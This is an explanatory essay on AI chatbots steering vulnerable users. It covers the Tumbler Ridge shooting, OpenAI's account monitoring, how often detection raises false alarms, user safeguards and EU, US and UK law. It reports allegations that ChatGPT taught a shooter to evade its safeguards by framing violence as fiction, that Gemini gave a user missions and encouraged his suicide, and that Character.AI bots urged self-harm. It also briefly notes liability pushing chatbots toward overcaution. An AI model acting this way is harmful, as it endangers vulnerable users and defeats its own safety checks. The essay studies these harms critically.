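On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. DW reports eight dead, while JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports nine because it includes Van Rootselaar.

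OpenAI had noticed Van Rootselaar eight months earlier, as its vice president of global policy explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025, an automated system detected her ChatGPT account and sent it to human reviewers, who found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for telling the police. OpenAI closed the account, and she then used a second one. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but the company discovered the second account only after her name became public.

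Detection worked in June, and the failure came afterwards. Closing her account also removed most of OpenAI's ability to monitor her. Unless software had linked her two accounts, any record of her trajectory would have restarted with the second. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk by sending her to another chatbot.

People disagree about who decided not to alert the police. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports on 30 complaints filed in September by students, teachers and others who were at the school. They allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies that public relations played any part. Sam Altman has apologised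 to the town for not alerting the police.

OpenAI had a procedure for referring cases to the authorities and decided that this one did not meet its criteria, although Varga writes that no mechanism existed to pass on the warning. The company has since loosened those criteria. Staff can now identify a possible risk of imminent violence even if a user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police and wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account if it discovered it today.

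We can't know whether a referral would have saved anyone. The police already knew Van Rootselaar. They had gone to her home after she started a fire, and had once confiscated guns there but later returned them. She had also been hospitalized against her will. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged a man in Washington state with conspiracy, alleging that he knew about the plan and did not alert the police. If so, evidence of the plan existed outside her conversations with the chatbot.

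*Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026) describes a magazine article alleging that ChatGPT told the shooter how to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The article does not describe its sources. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covers a later report that ChatGPT joined in graphic violent fantasies in the months before the attack.

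Neither allegation means ChatGPT suggested the shooting. But a chatbot teaching someone to evade its safeguards is alarming whoever the user is, and reviewers who ask only whether the user is dangerous could easily miss it.

### What threat-assessment checklists could add

Professionals who assess threats of violence have studied trajectories for much longer than AI companies have. They use one checklist, TRAP-18 (the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol), to assess people who might commit terrorism alone. Eight of its 18 items are warning behaviours that call for prompt attention, such as fixation, preparation and "leakage" (telling someone else about a plan). The other ten are longer-term characteristics, including a personal grievance and dependence on an online community.

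Such a checklist could give companies better definitions. An engineer might measure fixation by counting how often Daniel mentions his father. An assessor would also ask whether the fixation is growing or damaging his work and friendships. Separating urgent signs from background ones would also help, because loneliness alone should not trigger an alert.

But assessors use TRAP-18 to organise their judgement about someone who has already worried people, not to search through millions of strangers. They can also talk to that person's family, teachers and employers, while a company usually knows only what the person types.

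The larger gap is that the items cover only the person being assessed, not what a chatbot has been telling them. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessor in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that chatbots produce "facilitated fixation", in which vulnerable people get validation for how they feel and an action plan within minutes. Her description fits amplification well. To detect steering, an assessor would also have to find out who introduced the goal and whether the chatbot pushed the person toward it.

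Assessors could start by routinely asking which AI services a person uses, how often, and what they talk about, as Varga suggests. This requires no new monitoring and might be the most useful of his proposals.

### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three groups. The last column applies them to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

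| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so we can't add them up. The message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, while the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change a lot as its methods improve.

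Sharma and colleagues found severe vulnerability in about one in 300 Claude conversations. This rate is higher than any of OpenAI's figures, but the studies used different definitions, and OpenAI counted users rather than conversations.

These figures describe the user's state, not the number of people a chatbot is steering, which could be far smaller.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a service has 10 million users and its chatbot is steering 100 of them. A detector catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else:

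- 0.9 × 100 = 90 people correctly flagged
- 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000 people wrongly flagged

Fewer than one in 100 of the detector's flags is correct, even though it hardly ever makes a mistake about any particular person. It checks so many unaffected people that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than real cases. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where an accurate test can still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

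A second, independent check can help a great deal. If it also catches 90% of real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the first check's false alarms, it would remove 99% of those false alarms but miss 10% of the real cases the first check caught.

| | Steered users flagged | Other users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | 81 | About 100 | 45% |

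The two checks together have now missed 19 of the 100, and more than half of the remaining flags are still wrong. On a service with 800 million users and the same rates, about 8,000 people would still be wrongly flagged after both checks. If the company ran the checks every week and they wrongly flagged new people each time, the total would keep growing.

The benefit of a second check depends on its being independent of the first. If both checks use similar models to read the same text, they will tend to make the same mistakes. A second check that removed only half of the false alarms would leave 5,000 of them.

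People could do the second check, but reviewing the first 10,090 flags at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, and nobody could read a log like Gavalas's in ten minutes. People also disagree with each other. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. It would help if the two checks looked for different evidence. The first might look for a chatbot pressing an aim, and the second might trace who introduced that aim.

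A company can learn that a new model is worse even if it can't identify which users the model steered. Suppose a new model steers 200 users instead of 100. The first check would produce about 10,180 flags instead of 10,090, a difference that chance could easily cause. After the second check, about 262 flags would remain instead of 181, and chance would rarely cause an increase that large. The company could then fix the model.

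### Privacy, wrongful referral and appeal

Counting cases this way intrudes less on users than keeping a file on each one. Sharma and colleagues used a tool that summarizes groups of similar conversations, so researchers can study patterns without reading anyone's chats. But the same privacy protections limited them to single transcripts. If a chatbot raised the letter once a night for a week, each of the seven conversations would look harmless on its own.

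Following Daniel's conversations across sessions requires some record of his grief. A company could limit the intrusion by recording mainly what the chatbot did, such as "proposed a letter, user declined, proposed it again", and deleting the record after a few weeks. An employee or hacker who read even that record would learn something about his family.

AI companies have also promised some customers not to read their conversations. Mother Jones reports that more than 9 million people use ChatGPT through business plans, and that AI companies seldom examine conversations on such plans. A threat assessor who described half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots said most concerned possible violence at corporate workplaces.

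The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. If the chatbot just stops mentioning the letter, 10,000 false alarms do little harm. If an employee reads each conversation, 10,000 people lose some privacy needlessly. If police officers visit, even 100 false alarms are a lot.

Michael German, a former FBI agent who investigated violent extremism, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that the police have often responded badly to reports. If a chatbot has told a user that federal agents are watching him, as Gemini allegedly told Gavalas, a visit from the police could seem to confirm it.

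The police are the wrong people to tell about most steering. Daniel, for example, has threatened nobody. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Referral makes more sense when there is a credible threat to other people, whether the user or the AI first suggested the harm. The company should then give the police both sides of the conversation, within the limits of the law, because officers who read only the user's messages could mistake the AI's instruction for the user's own plan.

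OpenAI's looser criteria will probably lead to more referrals of harmless people as well as dangerous ones. The New Republic objects that OpenAI itself defines "imminent and credible" and that the public can see little of how it does so. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI published similar figures for violence referrals, including how many the police found groundless, outsiders could judge whether the threshold is right.

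People can appeal OpenAI's enforcement decisions, such as bans. But an appeal is much less useful to someone who never learns that software flagged them or that an employee read their messages, and it comes too late for someone the police have already visited. A company could tell people afterwards that they were flagged or that their messages were read, unless that would endanger someone.

A steered user may also have the unusual defence that the idea was the chatbot's. A reviewer could check this only with the complete log, so the company would have to keep it until the appeal was over and give the user a copy. Otherwise a ban could cut the user off from the only evidence in their favour.

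## Safeguards and legal duties

When a company detects a problem, banning the user is rarely the best response. Dukić and colleagues warn that closing an account may only postpone the harm, because the person can move to another chatbot. The company can instead change what the chatbot does, and which step in the recruiter's sequence this interrupts depends on the change.

| Step | Safeguard | In Daniel's conversations |
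|---|---|---|
| Build rapport | Limits on claims of sentience or exclusive love | The chatbot is kind, but never tells him that only it understands him |
| Separate him from others | Encouragement of human contact | It asks about the friend who invited him to lunch |
| Give the pain a meaning | Memory that does not carry a delusion forward | Its notes record that he suspects the hospital, not that the hospital hid a mistake |
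| Offer a role | Leaving a role-play that he seems to take as real | The lighthouse spirit stops speaking when he asks whether it is really in danger |
| Raise small requests to larger ones | No real-world errands for a user in crisis | It doesn't send him to confront the nurse |
| Answer doubts | Handover to a person | When he wonders whether he imagined it all, it helps him reach someone who can talk it through |

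The first step, finding someone in crisis, has no safeguard because Daniel opened the app himself.

### What each safeguard might achieve

Companies and researchers have measured few of these safeguards, and mostly by what the chatbot wrote, not by what happened to the user.

The case for limiting declarations of love is indirect. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmer models made people sadder to say goodbye, but people never rated them as more helpful, so a company could probably make a chatbot less effusive without making it less useful. Telling users that they are talking to an AI seems to be a much weaker safeguard. Jonathan Gavalas and Thongbue Wongbandue both received such reminders. A reminder can't do much if the same chatbot contradicts it a minute later, so the limit has to cover what the persona claims about itself.

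OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable replies to emotionally reliant users by about 80%. The estimate doesn't measure whether those users saw more of their friends. Advice to turn to friends or family can also be wrong, since some people confide in a chatbot because their family is dangerous, and someone who has nobody may hear "talk to a friend" as a dismissal.

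Memory is harder to get right because a fresh start should stop a chatbot from building on its own earlier delusional messages, but would also erase warning signs like those in OpenAI's safety summaries. A company could try to keep the warning signs and record who made every other claim, including who first mentioned the letter.

When a user seems to believe a role-play is real, the model should stay out of character until the user clearly understands that the persona is fictional. Lu and colleagues got fewer harmful replies by keeping a model's activations close to those of its normal character, but they didn't test whether a confused user would then stop believing the story. Staying out of character will annoy users who ask "is this real?" as part of the game.

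Errands are easier to define than delusions, because an errand usually involves a place, a person or a time. A rule might let the chatbot suggest medical help and contact with people Daniel trusts, but stop it from suggesting other projects while he is in crisis or returning to anything he had refused. Banning all suggestions would go too far, since he should hear that chest pain needs a doctor and that lunch with his friend sounds nice. The narrower rule would have prevented the letter, or at least the second mention of it. Amplification, as in Jaswant Singh Chail's case, needs a separate rule. Nobody seems to have published a test of either rule.

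Giving a user a helpline number is a weak form of handover. Gemini allegedly gave Gavalas one many times. In a stronger form, a trained person would join the conversation, or the chatbot would contact a friend the user had chosen in advance. Dukić and colleagues want companies to have routes to support, with written criteria and advice from mental health specialists, for people who are far below the threshold for calling the police. Staff would be expensive, and because most alarms are false, they would contact many people who did not need them.

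### When a safeguard hurts the user

Withdrawing a chatbot suddenly can cause grief, as it did for many users of GPT-4o. If Daniel's sister died six weeks ago and the company now takes away the chatbot he talks to each night, it removes a risk but also gives him a second loss to grieve. Gradual withdrawal is probably kinder. When Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors in 2025, it gave about four weeks' notice and reduced the daily time limit before the final date.

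A hostile refusal can also reinforce what the user already believes. If he thinks everyone despises him, a chatbot that insults him and ends the conversation may strengthen that belief, much as the letter from the soldier's mother strengthened her son's faith in Lofland and Stark's study. Claude, which did best in the extremism tests, disputed the user's claims but kept talking. Because analysts played the user, the tests can't show whether a real user would have calmed down.

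### Does European law protect grieving people?

Two bans in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which have applied since February 2025, come closest to a law against steering. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits a person's vulnerability and distorts their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. But the vulnerability must come from age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation.

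*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that loneliness falls outside this list because the ban covers people who belong to certain groups, not individual and possibly temporary states. By that reasoning, grief falls outside it too. The Act's preamble gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples of a "specific social situation". These are very different from temporary distress, though a lawyer might argue that a man who has just lost his sister is also in such a situation.

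Mental illness is more likely to qualify, as a disability. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI therapy under the EU AI Act* quotes an official example of a banned system, a therapy chatbot that exploits people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. BEUC doubts that a temporary disability would qualify. If the people in the earlier cases had lived in Europe, the 13-year-old with the school laptop would have qualified because of age, and Wongbandue probably because of age or the effects of his stroke. Gavalas, an adult with no known diagnosis, might not have qualified.

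Article 5(1)(a), the ban on harmful manipulation, protects everyone, so a grieving person doesn't need to fit a category. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, into service or to use.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
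3. These techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour substantially, or have that effect, so that the person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission says the ban also covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", even though the word "purposefully" seems to exclude aims that no company intended. Its example is a model that learns manipulation from its training data, for which it cites Carroll and colleagues, or from human feedback, which is roughly what happened in Williams and colleagues' experiment. The Commission's reading is the clearest official statement in these laws that a goal chosen by an AI can break the rules.

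There is an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the company has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. If a chatbot presses an unwanted project on one grieving user in 10,000, its maker will call this incidental, but a regulator might answer that it happens every day. The Commission also wants the bans read narrowly because the fines are so high, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. Its guidelines are an interpretation that a court could reject.

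BEUC argues that the design of AI companions already violates the manipulation ban, but no court has ruled on this. It also objects to the threshold of significant harm, because this in effect permits manipulation that causes less harm. The harm from Daniel's letter probably falls below the threshold unless the letter destroys his family or his health. If the allegations in the Gavalas case are true, the harm there was far above the threshold, and the dispute would be over whether Gemini's behaviour counted as a manipulative technique.

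Consumer law defines vulnerability more broadly. As BEUC explains, official guidance on the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats vulnerability as "dynamic and situational", which could easily include grief. But the directive concerns commercial decisions, such as whether to buy or keep a subscription. It would help Daniel if the chatbot used his grief to sell him a sleep programme, but it would hardly help if the chatbot persuaded him to write to his father. European law therefore protects a grieving person better against an operator's goal than against one the AI has chosen.

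### What American states require

New York and California have laws specifically about AI companions. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026.

| | California, SB 243 | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | A protocol for preventing such content and referring users to crisis services | A protocol for detecting such thoughts and referring users to crisis services |
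| Telling users it is an AI | When a reasonable person could be misled | At the start, and every three hours in a long conversation |
| Extra rules for known minors | A reminder to take a break every three hours, and limits on sexual content | None |
| Who can enforce it | An injured user can sue | The state's attorney general |

Neither law depends on what the company intended, so both can apply even when nobody intended the outcome. But they cover only a few subjects. In a case like Gavalas's, they would apply to the last days, when the chatbot allegedly encouraged his suicide, but not to the earlier trips to a storage facility. Daniel could spend two hours a night on the letter without ever seeing a second reminder.

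How these laws define the systems they cover may matter as much as the duties they impose. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship, while California's covers chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs. A general assistant fits California's definition more easily. Dukić and colleagues recommend classifying chatbots by how they work and how people use them, because assistants and companions are becoming harder to tell apart.

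The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into AI companions in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. This kind of inquiry collects information and creates no new legal duties.

States have gone further by suing under existing consumer protection laws. On October 14, 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI in separate state courts. They say the harms were foreseeable and that the company misled people about how well it tests ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it’s hurting kids* (2026). Arizona also objects to ChatGPT's design and alleges that it sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in parents and friends, Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports.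 The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Florida had already sued in June, and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes.

OpenAI cites its protections for young users, including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it introduced in August. The Associated Press notes that all of the alleged incidents may have happened before that version was introduced. The watchdog Common Sense Media says some of the version's protections don't work as intended.

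Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes passages made public in October, in which characters allegedly insulted users and urged them to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi could not reproduce this behaviour on the current service, and the full circumstances of the original chats are unclear. Some of these aims may have come from the people who created the characters.

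A deception claim is a limited remedy for steering because it depends on the gap between what a company promised and what it sold. A company that promised less would be safer from such a claim, even if its chatbot behaved just as badly.

### Britain's gap is still open

Britain's Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot that talks only to its user, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. Private companion chatbots largely fit that description. An assistant that searches the web is covered, though a user could confide the same things to a companion chatbot.

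Parliament has not yet closed this gap, but the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on April 29, 2026, lets ministers extend the rules to AI services. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the Act "only lays the groundwork". On December 8 the government opened a consultation on how to use this power. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers are asking how to close the gap, not whether to. The consultation runs until January 26, 2027, with regulations to follow later that year, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

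Even then, the new duties would concern illegal content, such as material that encourages suicide or terrorism. Companies would have to assess and reduce the risk of producing it, or face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue. No single message about Daniel's letter is illegal. Dukić and colleagues want Ofcom to require companies to assess harm that builds up over a whole conversation, which would address steering much better. But if the regulations cover only illegal content, Ofcom could examine only how a conversation came to produce it.

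### Which rules reach an aim that nobody intended?

| Basis of the duty | What someone must prove | Does it reach an AI-chosen goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | A person or company meant to manipulate or harm | No |
| Foreseeable effect | This kind of harm was predictable, and the company took too few precautions | Yes, if the harm was predictable |
| Product liability | A defect in the product caused an injury | Yes, if the goal resulted from a defect |

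A legal duty that depends on intent works well against someone who writes a chatbot character to recruit terrorists, and it protects companies from punishment for accidents. But it also gives a company little reason to look for goals its model has developed, because the company can't intend to pursue a goal it doesn't know about.

Foreseeability depends on how precisely we describe the harm. Nobody at Google could have predicted that Gemini would send Gavalas to a particular storage facility near Miami's airport, as it allegedly did. They could much more easily have predicted that a chatbot might draw someone into a fantasy and give them a mission, because *The New York Times* had described Eugene Torres's experience with ChatGPT two months before Gavalas began using Gemini. Courts would have to choose between these descriptions, and the choice could decide the case.

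This kind of duty can make chatbots too cautious. A company that fears blame for every suggestion may stop its chatbot from telling Daniel to see a doctor about his chest. But the duty can also give companies a reason to test for steering. The European exception for incidental manipulation is available only to companies that have taken precautions, so a company that tests and acts on the results has a better defence than one that avoids testing.

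Product liability depends on the product itself, not on anyone's state of mind. In many American states, a claimant must show that a safer design was available, so every safeguard that proves cheap and effective strengthens the case against a company that left it out. But it can be hard to decide what counts as the product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let claims against Character.AI over a 14-year-old's death proceed, but treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned its design, not the ideas expressed in it. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury tested the distinction. In the lawsuit over Gavalas's death, it is hard to separate an invented mission, which looks like an idea, from a chatbot's failure to leave a role-play, which looks like a design fault.

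A new European directive on defective products expressly counts software as a product, covers medically recognised psychological injury, and applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. Claimants don't have to prove that the company was at fault, but they must show that a defect caused the damage, and a person in crisis usually has several other reasons for what they did. A judge can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. That could matter a great deal to families who have no copy of a dead relative's conversations with a chatbot.
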